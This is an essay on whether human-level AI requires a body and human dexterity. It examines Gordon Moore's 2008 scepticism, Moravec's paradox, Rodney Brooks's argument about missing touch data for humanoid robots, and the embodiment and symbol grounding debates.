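# Whether machines need bodies and dexterous hands to reach human-level general capability

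## Gordon Moore's remark and the four claims in it

Human-level general capability means doing about as well as people across the range of things people do. That range includes proving theorems and drafting contracts, but also frying eggs, changing nappies and buttoning shirts. A machine with this capability would be an artificial general intelligence, or AGI, although that term has several competing definitions. Researchers disagree about whether a machine must match people at manual tasks to count as AGI. Some hold that a machine without a body could never become generally intelligent. Others treat hands as a separate engineering problem that robot builders will eventually solve, regardless of progress on intelligence. The dispute stems from Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, proved easier for computers than perception and movement.

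In 2008 Gordon Moore, co-founder of the chip maker Intel, gave a short opinion that combines several of these positions. Moore was a chemist by training, not a roboticist. He is best known for Moore's law, which began as a magazine article in 1965. He had noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year and, as he told Courtland (2015), in *The Law That's Not a Law*, "just did a wild extrapolation" for the next ten years. Writers who expect machines to overtake people soon have often cited that trend, but Moore did not share their expectation.

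### Where the remark comes from

The remark appeared in IEEE Spectrum's *The Singularity* (2008), a special report in the magazine's June issue. The singularity is a hypothetical turning point that follows the building of a machine more intelligent than people. As IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture* described the idea, that machine would create a smarter one, which would create one smarter still, with each generation lasting weeks or days. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), the essay that popularized the term, likened the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth.

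Most of the issue dealt with consciousness, brain science and the hope of uploading a mind into a computer. One feature collected short opinions from ten well-known technologists and scientists, including Moore. "I am a skeptic," he said, adding that he did not think "this kind of thing is likely to happen, at least for a long time". He admitted, "And I don't know why I feel that way." He said that what evolution had produced in humans "involves a lot more than just the intellectual capability", and gave the example, "You can manipulate your fingers and other parts of your body." He did not see "how machines are going to overcome that overall gap" and become as complex as people, even if engineers made them "intellectually more capable than humans". Andy Ross's edited reprint of the report and Future Timeline's obituary, *Gordon Moore (1929-2023)* (2023), give the same wording apart from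 spelling and punctuation.

Other sceptics in the feature gave different reasons. Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, thought that intelligence depends largely on experience and training, and that exponential growth always runs out of resources. The psychologist Steven Pinker answered that being able to imagine a future is not evidence that it will happen. In Ross's reprint, Moore is the only one of the ten who mentions fingers or the body.

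The remark is weak evidence about machines, and Moore more or less conceded this when he admitted that he did not know the source of his doubt. Similar hunches of his had failed before. In the 2015 interview he told Courtland that he had never been able to see past the next couple of generations of chips, beyond which there always seemed to be a wall. "But those walls keep receding," he said. Progress in robot hands may not follow the same pattern, because chips have an advantage that Moore, in the same interview, said he did not see in many other technologies. When engineers make the parts of a chip smaller, the parts get faster and more reliable and use less power, all at once, whereas shrinking a robot's finger does not improve it.

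Moore's own company was more hopeful. In August 2008, two months after the special report, Intel (2008) announced that its chief technology officer, Justin Rattner, expected the gap between humans and machines to close by 2050.

Moore had doubted thinking machines before, on different grounds. According to *Moore Says Nanoelectronics Face Tough Challenges*, a news report that The Kurzweil Library dates to March 10, 2005, he told reporters in San Francisco that computers as engineers then built them would never think like humans. He said the brain works "in a highly parallel and relatively sloppy" way, whereas a conventional computer fetches and carries out instructions one after another. That doubt was about intellect, but in 2008 he was still unconvinced even when he supposed, for the sake of argument, that machines had surpassed people intellectually.

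### Four claims

A reader can take at least four claims from what Moore said:

1. Human-level capability includes bodily skill by definition.
2. General intelligence cannot arise or exist without a body.
3. Machines will not gain human dexterity, at least for a long time.
4. Without dexterity, even a superior intellect achieves less.

People who cite Moore's remark do not always distinguish its four claims, and sometimes they leave out the body. *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010), a student page at Stanford, attributes Moore's doubt about the singularity to the complexity with which the human brain operates. But Moore meant the complexity of the whole human, including the fingers, and he was willing to suppose that machines had already surpassed the human brain.

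The first of the four claims is about the meaning of a phrase, and no experiment could refute it. The second is a thesis about minds. The third is a forecast, which a good enough robot would disprove. The fourth is about how useful hands are to someone who is already very clever. A person can accept one claim and reject another, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks came close to doing so in the same issue of the magazine. He listed four abilities that any true AGI would need, including "the manual dexterity of a 6-year-old child", which makes bodily skill part of the definition. Yet he saw no reason why humanoid robots should not have dexterous arms and hands by mid-century.

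### The mathematician and the shirt

Suppose a machine excels at mathematics but cannot button a shirt. Such mathematical ability is no longer hard to imagine. *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (Bauschard, 2026) recounts that in November 2026 a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The machine's inability to button a shirt is an assumption, made in order to ask what would follow from it.

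To button a shirt, a person pinches the edge of the button with one hand, finds the hole with the other, mostly by feel, then tilts the button and pushes it through while a thumb draws the cloth over it. If the cloth slides away, the person notices and starts again. Roboticists call all moving and changing of objects by contact *manipulation*, including crude acts such as shoving a door open with a hip. *Dexterity* is skill in handling varied objects with hands or grippers, including judging force, using touch and recovering from slips. Picking a house key out of a pocket full of coins takes dexterity. A *degree of freedom* is one independent way in which a joint or mechanism can move. A door on its hinges has one, because it can only swing, while a human hand has many and uses a good number of them together to button a shirt.

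Moore's remark does not distinguish between two reasons the machine might fail. It might have no hands, or it might have excellent mechanical hands, with as many degrees of freedom as a person's, and be unable to control them. In the second case, it is hard to say whether the failure is bodily or intellectual. *Waiting for the Rapture*, the introduction to the special report, lists pattern recognition and "fine control of muscles" as two things that evolution honed the brain to do fantastically well. If controlling fingers is part of what brains are for, then a machine that fumbles with good hands has a gap in its intelligence, and Moore's line between intellectual capability and fingers is less clear than it sounds. One could reply that "intellectually" ordinarily refers to reasoning and knowledge, which is surely how Moore meant it. That is fair, but the engineer still has to solve a problem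 of computation as well as one of motors and joints.

If human-level capability includes bodily skill by definition, the machine has not reached it, and proving more theorems will not change that. Someone who defines the level by intellectual work alone will say that the machine may well have reached it. People who hold these two definitions can agree on every fact about the machine and still disagree about whether it has reached human level. Moore's words fit the first definition well. He said that there is more to a human than intellect, and that an "overall gap" would remain after machines had pulled ahead in intellect, so he was evidently comparing them with the whole person.

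**If general intelligence needs a body**, the shirt matters much less. *Embodiment* means having a body, physical or simulated, through which a system senses and acts on its surroundings. A robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into a chair leg and turns away is embodied, though it has no fingers, so a machine could meet this requirement and still be unable to handle a shirt. People who think a body is necessary often have *grounding* in mind, the connection between a system's symbols or internal states and the things they are about. Anyone who has bitten into a lemon can connect the word "sour" to a taste. A person who had only read the word would lack that connection, though people disagree about whether much else would be missing.

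Suppose the mathematical machine has never had any kind of body. This claim implies that its talent, however deep, is narrow, and that it will fail at problems outside mathematics that look purely intellectual. A bodiless machine that did as well as people in every intellectual field would be a serious counterexample, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not refute the claim, because mathematics is only one field.

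The words "arise or exist" also cover two theses, since a mind might need a body to develop but be able to do without one afterwards. The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi drew this distinction in the special report, though about consciousness rather than intelligence. They argued that consciousness does not require interaction with an environment, because dreamers are conscious while nearly cut off from their surroundings. They called it "a different matter" whether consciousness requires such interaction in early childhood to develop.

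Moore's remark neither supports nor contradicts this claim. He supposed, without objecting, that machines had become "intellectually more capable than humans" while still lacking what human bodies can do. Someone convinced that intellect depends on the body would have objected to that supposition. But Moore did not deny the claim by accepting it, because people often grant for the sake of argument things they think will never happen, and the machines he was imagining may have had clumsy bodies.

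**If machines will not gain human dexterity for a long time**, the machine mathematician will remain unable to button a shirt, perhaps for decades, however much its mathematics improves. Of the four claims, this is the one Moore states most directly, in the words "I don't see how machines are going to overcome that overall gap". The phrase "at least for a long time" comes earlier in his answer and applies to the singularity, so readers who extend it to dexterity are making an inference, though a reasonable one. Moore also gave no number of years in the words quoted. *The Singularity*, a May 2008 blog post summarising the feature, counted only three of the ten as expecting a singularity within 70 years, and Moore was not one of them. That suggests the timescale he had in mind for the singularity, but not for dexterity. A fair test of the forecast would also have to cover more than one task,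 because a device that fastened a single pattern of shirt, clamped flat on a table, would button shirts without having anything like human dexterity.

The claim that **a superior intellect achieves less without dexterity** is trivially true in its weak form, since a machine that can't button a shirt has one less thing it can do. In its strong form, the claim is that the machine falls short in things that matter a great deal, such as running laboratory experiments, nursing the sick or building better machines. Moore needs something like the strong form, or else the inclusive definition, for his answer to bear on the question. The magazine had asked about the singularity, which requires machines that can produce better machines. Dexterity has no obvious role in that if producing a better machine takes only thought, but it is relevant if somebody also has to build the machine.

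By late 2026 some heads of AI companies were announcing the singularity on the basis of AI's intellectual abilities alone. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, claimed that it had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, thought it evident that the singularity was in its early stages. In *Import AI 477*, Clark published the text of a lecture given at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok, and said the lecture was inspired by AI "beginning to operate at the frontier of human science, sometimes autonomously". Moore had already allowed for machines like that in 2008 and was still doubtful.

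Moore's doubt may not have been justified. A machine that cannot button a shirt can ask somebody to do it, and a machine that designs a chip can send the design to a factory. Moore's own industry relies on expensive equipment that does what no hand could. He told Courtland that Intel started with three million dollars in all, and that by 2015 this would not have paid for installing one manufacturing tool. How much a machine mathematician loses by lacking dexterity therefore depends a good deal on who or what will carry out its instructions.

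## The case that matching people means matching their hands

Moore could not say why he doubted that machines would close the gap. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had published a reason twenty years earlier in his book *Mind Children* (1988). In a passage reprinted in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he observed that it was fairly easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. Others later named this observation Moravec's paradox.

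His explanation was evolutionary. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors depended on seeing and moving to survive, so natural selection kept improving the parts of the brain that do those things. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and selection has had little time to improve it. People overlook the older skills because everybody has them, and they admire reasoning because they are bad at it. Matching a person at picking up chess pieces is therefore harder than matching them at chess, because selection has been refining the physical skill since long before there were people, while the reasoning used in chess is recent and rather poor. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) concluded that "in an absolute sense, reasoning is much easier than perceiving and acting".

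Moravec recalled in *Robots That Rove* (1984) that the first artificial intelligence programs played games and proved theorems "almost on the first try". Around 1965, researchers connected computers to cameras and mechanical arms. They simplified the task by using bright blocks on a dark table, but their programs, though larger and run on more powerful machines, only sometimes found and grabbed a block. The Stanford Cart, a mobile robot retired in 1980, computed for about fifteen minutes before each metre of travel and took about five hours to cross a large room. By 1991, Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but a person had to type in the moves. Moravec thought that a robot able to find and move ordinary chess pieces would still be complicated and unreliable.

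Moore spoke of hands as something people have in addition to intellect, whereas Moravec held that perceiving and moving are most of what a brain is for. In *Mind Children* he called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", and said that it works only because it rests on a much older and mostly unconscious knowledge of how to see and move. In 1991 he said that AI researchers, by imitating some aspects of rational thought, had dealt with "about one millionth of the problem". If he was right, a definition of human-level capability that omits hands leaves out a large part of what the brain evolved to do.

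That number deserves little trust, because Moravec was estimating computing power. He compared the nerve circuits of the retina with computer-vision programs that do similar work, concluded that matching a retina takes a billion calculations per second, and scaled this up to ten trillion for a whole brain. The average computer of 1991 was about a million times too slow. A single graphics processor now does well over ten trillion calculations per second, but nobody has used one to give a robot human dexterity. Either the estimate was far too low, or computing power was not the main obstacle.

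Moravec was also much more hopeful than Moore. In 1991 he expected "universal robots" to arrive between 2000 and 2010, able to handle most objects, clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals. He expected robots with human perceptual and motor abilities from about 2050. Moravec (1998) recalled in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* that *Mind Children* had forecast humanlike performance on ten-thousand-dollar computers in forty years, which would be 2028. The universal robots did not arrive on time, so Moravec underestimated how hard it is to handle objects, even though he had explained why it is hard. His argument gives a reason to expect machines to master reasoning before handling, but it doesn't show how long handling will take, so doubts like Moore's about the timing need some further reason.

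### Which tasks researchers choose

Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientist who wrote the January 2026 essay *Fact checking*, thinks the paradox is largely an illusion and says nobody has ever tested it. Every possible task could be plotted on a chart by how hard it is for people and how hard it is for AI. Judging an image's brightness and playing tic-tac-toe are easy for both, and programmers solve thousands of such tasks without anyone remarking on it. Predicting stock prices and deciphering lost scripts are hard for both, so serious researchers tend to avoid them. The tasks that attract attention are those like soccer, which is easy for people and hard for machines, and searching the web, which is the reverse. Anyone who looks only at these will see a strong negative correlation, whatever the full chart looks like.

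At least one study has tried to measure how much evolution has refined different skills. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025), which looks at American jobs, estimates this from how much people differ in ability. The idea is that evolution has brought nearly everyone to a similar level at old skills such as feeling and moving, whereas people differ a good deal at tasks they find hard. The measure is ingenious but imperfect, because adults also differ very little at tic-tac-toe, which machines play easily.

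Narayanan's point seems right as an objection to a general law. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ege Erdil (2024) had already made only the weaker claim that a task's difficulty for people "at best weakly correlates" with its difficulty for AI. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but they could not outline the cats in a photograph as well as a person until the 2010s.

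The claim about hands does not depend on the general law, however, because it concerns only one family of tasks, which researchers have long worked on. Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who in 2008 listed a six-year-old's dexterity among the requirements for AGI, reviewed the history in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025). He notes that people have been trying to get robots to handle objects for more than 65 years. By 1961 Heinrich Ernst, a doctoral student at MIT, had a computer-controlled hand picking up and stacking blocks. Engineers developed grippers with two parallel fingers in the mid-1960s, and these are still the most common robot hands. One German company, Schunk, sells over a thousand varieties. Many laboratories have also built hands with jointed fingers. Factory owners would have had good reason to buy them, but according to Brooks nobody has made such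 fingers strong, robust and long-lasting enough for real industrial work.

Narayanan's argument against the evolutionary explanation is stronger. Seeing is also a very old skill, and people used to cite computer vision as an example of the paradox. They stopped after 2012 or so, when deep learning on graphics processors suddenly improved object recognition, using ideas largely worked out by the 1980s. Machines can evidently acquire an ancient skill quite quickly. Narayanan suggests that progress may depend instead on feedback, because a chess program can play millions of games and learn at once which moves were good, whereas nobody can grade millions of legal arguments that way.

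This would explain much of what has happened since. A computer can check a mathematical proof, and mathematics is where machines have advanced most dramatically. It would also explain the trouble with hands without appealing to evolution. A robot practising on shirts must either pick up real ones, which is slow, or practise on simulated cloth that may not behave like cloth. On this view, how long ago a skill evolved matters less than what data a learning system can get, and for hands much of the relevant data is what the fingertips feel.

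### What a hand feels

The human hand has 27 bones. More than thirty muscles move it, many of them in the forearm, where they pull on the fingers through long tendons. Each finger has three joints, and the knuckle at its base also lets it move sideways, so roboticists usually count four degrees of freedom per finger. Including the thumb, the hand has about twenty, not counting the wrist.

Engineers can come fairly close to that count, but they are much further from matching the skin. The hairless skin of the hand has about 17,000 sensory units that respond when something deforms it (Gentile, Cordella and Zollo, 2022, *Hierarchical Human-Inspired Control Strategies for Prosthetic Hands*). Brooks gives the same total, from a review of research by the Swedish physiologist Roland Johansson, and puts about 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. *Data-driven design guide for vibrotactile display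 layouts by continuous mapping* cites estimates of up to 241 touch fibres per square centimetre in the fingertips, about 58 in the palm and about 13 on the arms.

These units come in four types, which *A Survey of Multifingered Robotic Manipulation* matches to different kinds of deformation:

- Merkel cells respond to steady pressure, and so help a person feel the edge of a button.
- Meissner corpuscles respond to flutter, including the tiny vibrations of an object that has begun to slip.
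- Pacinian corpuscles lie deeper and pick up high-frequency vibration, such as the jolt when a tool in the hand strikes something.
- Ruffini endings, also deep, respond to sustained stretching of the skin, as when a heavy bag drags on the fingers.

There are also sensors below the skin. Some in the muscles register muscle length, and others in the tendons register tension, from which the nervous system can work out force.

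All this lets people hold things just tightly enough. A wet glass needs a firmer grip than a cardboard box, and the brain predicts how firm before the fingers touch the object, partly from how it looks. Gentile and colleagues report that if the skin's signals at first contact don't fit the prediction, the grip begins to change about a tenth of a second later. People normally squeeze only 10 to 40 percent harder than they must to stop the object slipping.

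Gentile and colleagues wrote about artificial hands for amputees. A human brain controls these hands, so if one is clumsy, a lack of general intelligence is not the reason. Most commercial models do little more than open and close, and amputees abandon them in large numbers. The rejection rate reaches 75 percent for hands controlled by electrical signals in the muscles. At the 2016 Cybathlon, where competitors attempted everyday tasks with artificial arms, the winner wore a simple arm powered by the body's own movements. Amputees ask for sensory feedback and a hand that does not let objects slip, among other things.

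This is decent evidence for Moore's suspicion that intellect does not by itself produce dexterity. But it isn't a clean test, because the wearer of a prosthetic hand can send only a few crude commands through the remaining muscles, while a robot's computer can control every motor in the hand directly.

Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University made two short films that show what fingertip touch contributes to dexterity. In the first, as Brooks describes it, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, she tries again with anaesthetised fingertips. She can still see, has full use of her muscles and can feel with the rest of her hand. She fails several times to get a match out of the box, then fails to pick up one that has fallen on the table. She goes back to the box, straightens the matches, gets hold of one and fumbles to turn it the right way round.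 She eventually lights it, but takes about four times as long.

A demonstration with one person can't show how much touch matters in general, but the result agrees with common experience. *Loss of haptic feedback impairs control of hand posture* mentions similar slips and failures in people whose fingers are very cold, and describes the lack of touch and force feedback as a serious limit on robots. However, surgeons work in gloves, and people with numb fingertips can handle a stable object well enough by gripping it harder.

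The woman in the films had also spent her life learning to use her hands with touch, and losing a sense might be worse than never having had it. If so, a robot trained without touch from the start could do better than she did. One of Brooks's readers raised the case of a woman born without a sense of touch who looks after herself and holds down a job. Brooks replied that, judging from videos, her dexterity is very different from other people's and would not be enough for factory work or nursing. He added that someone without touch cannot reach into the inner pocket of a bag, where they can't see, and pull out the right object. That last point is hard to answer, and it applies however the person learned to use their hands.

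### The missing record of touch

Brooks's own argument is about how companies train humanoid robots, which are shaped roughly like people. Investors have put very large sums into these machines, expecting them to take over jobs that people do now without changes to the workplace. Brooks says the robots must be as good with their hands as people are to do this. He borrows some test cases from his colleague Benjie Holson, who proposed a humanoid Olympics of fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old can do. In one, the robot must put a man's dress shirt with one sleeve inside out on a hanger and fasten at least one button. In another, it must clean peanut butter off its own hand.

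The companies hope to reach human-level dexterity through end-to-end learning, in which a neural network learns to map input directly to output, without engineer-designed stages in between. This has worked very well for speech-to-text, image labelling and language models. Brooks thinks people have drawn the wrong lesson from these successes, because in each case engineers first put the signal into a form suited to human senses or human language.

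Software processes speech before it reaches the network. It typically samples the sound some 16,000 times a second, boosts the high frequencies that distinguish consonants, cuts the signal into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds, and splits each slice into frequency bands. Much of this comes from telephone engineering, because companies that wanted to fit more calls on a wire had to find out which parts of a voice a listener needs.

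A camera outputs an image as a stream of numbers, which software rearranges into a grid so that neighbouring points in the scene are neighbours again. The networks that transformed computer vision after 2012 were convolutional. They apply the same pattern detectors at every position, so they can recognise a cat in any corner of the image. Kunihiko Fukushima, who pioneered the design in Japan in the 1970s, took the idea from studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys.

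A language model receives text that software has already split into pieces, drawn from a stock of about 50,000 for English. It turns each piece into a list of numbers, 12,288 of them in GPT-3, that place the piece near others that people use in similar ways. People invented writing to store language thousands of years before anyone trained a computer on text.

People have built no comparable technology for recording, storing, sending or playing back touch. Since Brooks holds that human dexterity depends on touch, he concludes that the companies are collecting the wrong data. He singles out Figure and Tesla, which train their humanoids largely on video of people doing chores. A video of a hand turning a key shows where the fingers go, but not how hard they press or what the person feels when the key sticks. Another common method is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through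 a task hundreds of times while a computer records the movements. The person steering usually gets little or no sense of force, and can't do much with the robot's fingers beyond opening and closing them. Holson, whom Brooks quotes, guesses from videos he has seen that the results are accurate to between one and three centimetres (a shirt button is about one centimetre across).

Brooks also criticizes what the robots learn from the data. Researchers usually aim for a policy, a rule that turns what the robot senses at this moment into its next action. People seem instead to follow a plan made up of smaller tasks, and use touch to adjust each step and to tell when it is complete. The woman who went back to straighten the matches was apparently doing something like this. Brooks makes this criticism more tentatively than his others, as a matter for research.

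### How much of the argument survives

In 2020 researchers at Google introduced the vision transformer, which cuts a picture into small squares and learns which squares are relevant to which others. Unlike a convolutional network, it has no built-in rule that a cat looks the same in every corner of the picture. A vision transformer tends to do worse than a convolutional network when trained on a modest number of pictures, but with enough of them it does as well or better. So engineers can sometimes replace built-in knowledge of human physiology with more data, and Brooks relies too heavily on that physiology.

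But a vision transformer can learn the structure of pictures because cameras recorded them, and no amount of training will recover a force that nothing recorded. This seems to be the stronger half of Brooks's argument, and it doesn't depend on his point about cats and monkeys.

Brooks's own essay suggests a reply to this argument. He admits that most researchers, himself included, expected a machine to need experience of the world before it could be fluent in language, and that language models proved them wrong. Text turned out to carry a great deal of indirect information about things no model has touched. Video may carry indirect information about force in the same way, since it can show a cushion denting or a fingertip flattening as it presses on something. Brooks says that visual data alone "can't possibly be enough", but he doesn't show this, and experiments could settle how much can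 be learned about force by watching.

For some tasks watching is clearly enough. Holson himself says that folding towels and T-shirts needs no feeling in the fingers, because the robot can see how it is holding the cloth and an error of a centimetre or two does no harm. In *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026), at least three of five robot policies succeeded at least 60 percent of the time on seven of eight tasks, from a set that included insertion as well as folding clothes, although the researchers had favoured tasks that robots were already doing well. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (2026) uses the same benchmark, RoboDojo. It rates the difficulty of precision tasks as roughly level with the ability of the best current policy, and finds open-ended tasks the hardest. That order would be surprising if touch were the only obstacle. These results don't show that robots can do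 without touch when their cameras can't see the work, as with the inner pocket of the bag or a button hidden by the robot's own fingers.

Brooks's claim is also limited to ordinary cameras, which he argues would not be enough. When readers suggested other kinds of sensor, he replied that he had no objection to them. He praises a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, a glove with a robot hand fixed to it about ten centimetres away. The robot hand copies the wearer's finger movements, and its touch sensors record what happens when it meets an object. This begins to supply the kind of data he says is missing, so the gap could close if enough people worked on it. His argument is a good reason to doubt training with ordinary cameras alone, but a weaker reason to think that machines will lack dexterity for a long time.

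Brooks thinks it will take more than ten years for anyone to profit from putting humanoids to work, even ones with only minimal dexterity. In his judgement, no laboratory has yet come close to real dexterity. After the research, it will take years to produce a solid demonstration, then more years to make a product worth its price. He bases this estimate mainly on experience, having sold robots for decades and visited well over a hundred factories. He also has a commercial interest in the answer, as do the people selling humanoids. His company makes wheeled robots for warehouses, and he complains that investors ask why he bothers when humanoids are about to take over.

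Brooks also does not expect robots to get cheaper the way computers did. In remarks that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, he concedes that today's robots may be about four times larger than they need to be to lift what a person lifts, so prices might eventually fall to a quarter of what they are now. Shrinking robots further would not work, because they have to be big enough to carry things like a laundry basket.

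The forecast would be wrong if someone profitably deployed a dexterous humanoid before September 2035. People may disagree about whether that has happened, because Brooks also predicts that within fifteen years there will be plenty of wheeled robots, many with two-fingered grippers or suction cups for hands, and that everyone will call them humanoids.

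## The case that general intelligence needs a body

Brooks's doubts about humanoids concern what they will be able to do with their hands. In 1990 he made a broader claim, that building any intelligent system would require connecting it to the physical world through sensors and motors. Moore never went that far. If Brooks's broader claim is right, the lack of a body should worry even people who only want a machine to prove theorems or draft contracts.

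The claim that general intelligence needs a body has at least three versions. In the developmental version, a mind has to learn through a body. A child learns what "heavy" means by lifting things, and would still know it if paralysed as an adult. In the constitutive version, bodily activity is part of thinking, as when someone turns a jigsaw piece to see whether it fits. In the biological version, only a system that must keep itself alive has anything at stake, and a system with nothing at stake cannot really care whether its beliefs are true.

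Suppose a robot spends ten years moving around and learns as much as a person does, and an engineer then copies its neural network onto a server with no cameras or motors. If a mind needs a body only for learning, the copy is as intelligent as the original, and one robot could do the learning for every computer. If bodily activity is part of thinking, the copy is less intelligent than the original. If intelligence depends on having to stay alive, even the original may never have been intelligent, since somebody else charged its batteries and repaired it.

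### Learning through a body

Alan Turing set out something like the developmental version in *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He suggested that the surest way to build a thinking machine would probably be to replace every part of a man with machinery, including television cameras, microphones, wheels, and motors for handling things. To find things out for itself, the machine would have to "roam the countryside", where he thought it would be a serious danger to the public. He added that it would still have no contact with food, sex or sport.

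Turing thought this plan too slow and impractical, and proposed starting with a brain that had little or no body. He suggested it might play games, learn languages, translate, break codes and do mathematics. He thought learning languages would be the most impressive of these, but doubted it was feasible because it seemed to depend too much on sense organs and movement. So Turing regarded a body as the reliable route to intelligence, but perhaps not the only one. His doubt about languages was too strong, as language models have since learned to write fluently from text alone.

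The doubt was reasonable, however, and the psychologist Stevan Harnad later gave the best-known argument for it. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad considered programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules based only on the symbols' shapes. He began with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules about the shapes of the characters. The answers make sense to the people outside, but the man doesn't know what they mean.

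In Harnad's example, someone has to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese, so every definition leads to more definitions. A person who already speaks another language might eventually work out the meanings by relying on that language and on experience of the world, as scholars have done with ancient scripts. But Harnad thought that someone learning Chinese as a first language from this dictionary would never find out what anything meant.

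His solution was to connect some of the words to the senses. Stored copies of the images that horses cast on the eye are enough for a learner to tell two horses apart. But images of horses shade into images of mules and donkeys, so to identify something as a horse, the learner also needs detectors, mostly acquired by experience, for the features that distinguish horses from whatever it might confuse them with. The word "horse" then names the things that set off those detectors. Once a few words are connected to the senses this way, the learner can acquire others by description. Someone who can pick out horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a sentence. Harnad and several colleagues later applied this idea to whole dictionaries in *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008). The regress stops if a reader already knows enough of the words that appear in definitions,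 and the question becomes how large that starting vocabulary has to be.

Harnad's solution requires much less than a human body. A camera and a learning program might supply the detectors, and he suggested using neural networks. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that he was criticising only symbolic AI, whereas Searle was also criticising neural networks. Language models are neural networks, so they aren't symbol systems in Harnad's sense. But a model trained only on text has learned about words from other words, which looks a lot like learning from the dictionary, so it seems fair to extend the problem to such models.

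Language models have shown that a system can learn a surprising amount from text alone, including how to translate, summarise and answer questions about horses. This doesn't refute Harnad's argument, because he was asking whether the symbols mean anything to the system itself, and fluent answers don't settle that. But it does make it less obvious that a system needs to understand its symbols in this sense to be capable.

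Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral student at Brown University, thinks that lacking a body matters and that language models' fluency hides the problem. In *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025), he considers the sentence "The fridge is in the apple". People reject it because they know fridges are larger than apples. A system that had never perceived either could reject it by putting "the fridge" and "the apple" in separate grammatical categories, with a rule that allows apples to be in fridges and no rule for the reverse. It would need a special rule for every sensible combination, but an enormous amount of text might supply those rules. Spiegel conjectures that language models work in roughly this way, and so have a model of syntax instead of the model of the world that people have.

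A system trained on text seems more likely to learn a rough size for each noun than a separate rule for each pair of nouns. Ten thousand nouns form about a hundred million ordered pairs, so the rules would take far more storage than ten thousand sizes. Spiegel himself says that training on text tends to produce whatever is easiest to learn, and the sizes look easier. They would be a small piece of knowledge about the world, learned without a body.

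Spiegel's other main premise is that some problems can't be turned into symbol manipulation. Two people can play a whole game of Othello with pen and paper, but they can't sweep a floor that way. This is true, and it shows that sweeping takes a body, but not that a system needs one to understand sweeping, let alone to do office work. Spiegel's claim that a true AGI must be able to repair a car, untie a knot and prepare food relies on a definition of AGI that includes bodily skill.

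Stronger evidence for the developmental version would come from comparing two animals that see the same things while only one of them acts. *A Call for Embodied AI* (Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl, 2024) cites an experiment of this kind that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. Held and Hein raised kittens in the dark and let them see only while harnessed in pairs to a carousel. One kitten in each pair walked, and its movements carried the other round in a basket. Only the kittens that walked learned to guide their movements by sight.

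Paolo and colleagues take this to show that interaction has a vital role in shaping cognitive abilities. But the passengers had bodies too. They lacked movement skills, such as reaching out a paw towards a surface or avoiding a drop, and they caught up after two days of walking about freely in the light. The experiment is good evidence that animals learn to coordinate sight and movement by moving, but it did not test reasoning.

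### Thinking with a body

In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus accused AI researchers of following a tradition, from Plato to Descartes, in which the body gets in the way of reason. They more or less had to follow it, because computers had no bodies, so anyone explaining intelligence as a computer program had to leave the body out. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later connected the idea with Leibniz, who had imagined an alphabet of human thoughts.

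Hubert Dreyfus thought that much of what people know is bodily skill that nobody can write down as rules. A learner driver may follow a rule about what speed to change gear at, while an experienced driver goes by the sound of the engine and the feel of the road, and usually can't say how. Adding rules would not help, because each one would need further rules for recognising when it applies. Dreyfus thought people escape this regress because their bodies and habits already make them familiar with the situation.

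According to a summary of *Mind Over Machine* (1986), which Dreyfus wrote with Stuart Dreyfus, he held that a machine with humanlike intelligence would need a body more or less like a person's and an upbringing in something like a human society. He did not think machine intelligence was impossible, and in a letter to the *New York Review of Books* he conceded that a catalogue of AI's failures proves nothing about what is possible. He wanted the optimists to show how a programmer could either spell out the human context or ignore it.

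Neural networks have met much of that challenge, because a network can learn a skill from examples even when its trainers cannot describe the skill. So Dreyfus was probably right that rules would not be enough, but wrong to think that a body was the only alternative. A follower of his today would have to argue that the examples are of the wrong kind, and that a system can't learn to recognise situations from descriptions without ever having been in one. For work that people do entirely in text, that argument is much harder to believe in 2026 than it was in 1972.

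Dreyfus also tended to choose risky examples. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) mocked Dreyfus's suggestion that no one could reasonably expect a computer-controlled arm to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Engineers have since built arms that beat amateur players.

Brooks (1990) came to a similar view by building robots, and in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* he called it the physical grounding hypothesis. It holds that an intelligent system must draw all its knowledge from physical sensors and express all its goals as physical action, so typing questions into it and reading the answers does not count. His robot Allen worked in layers. The lowest layer treated every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, so it moved away when anyone approached. The next made it set out in a random direction every ten seconds or so, and the third made it head for distant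 places. Another program, which had no representation of objects, combined two unreliable vision routines so that a robot would follow anything that moved, including a black bin dragged on a string and a pink plastic flamingo.

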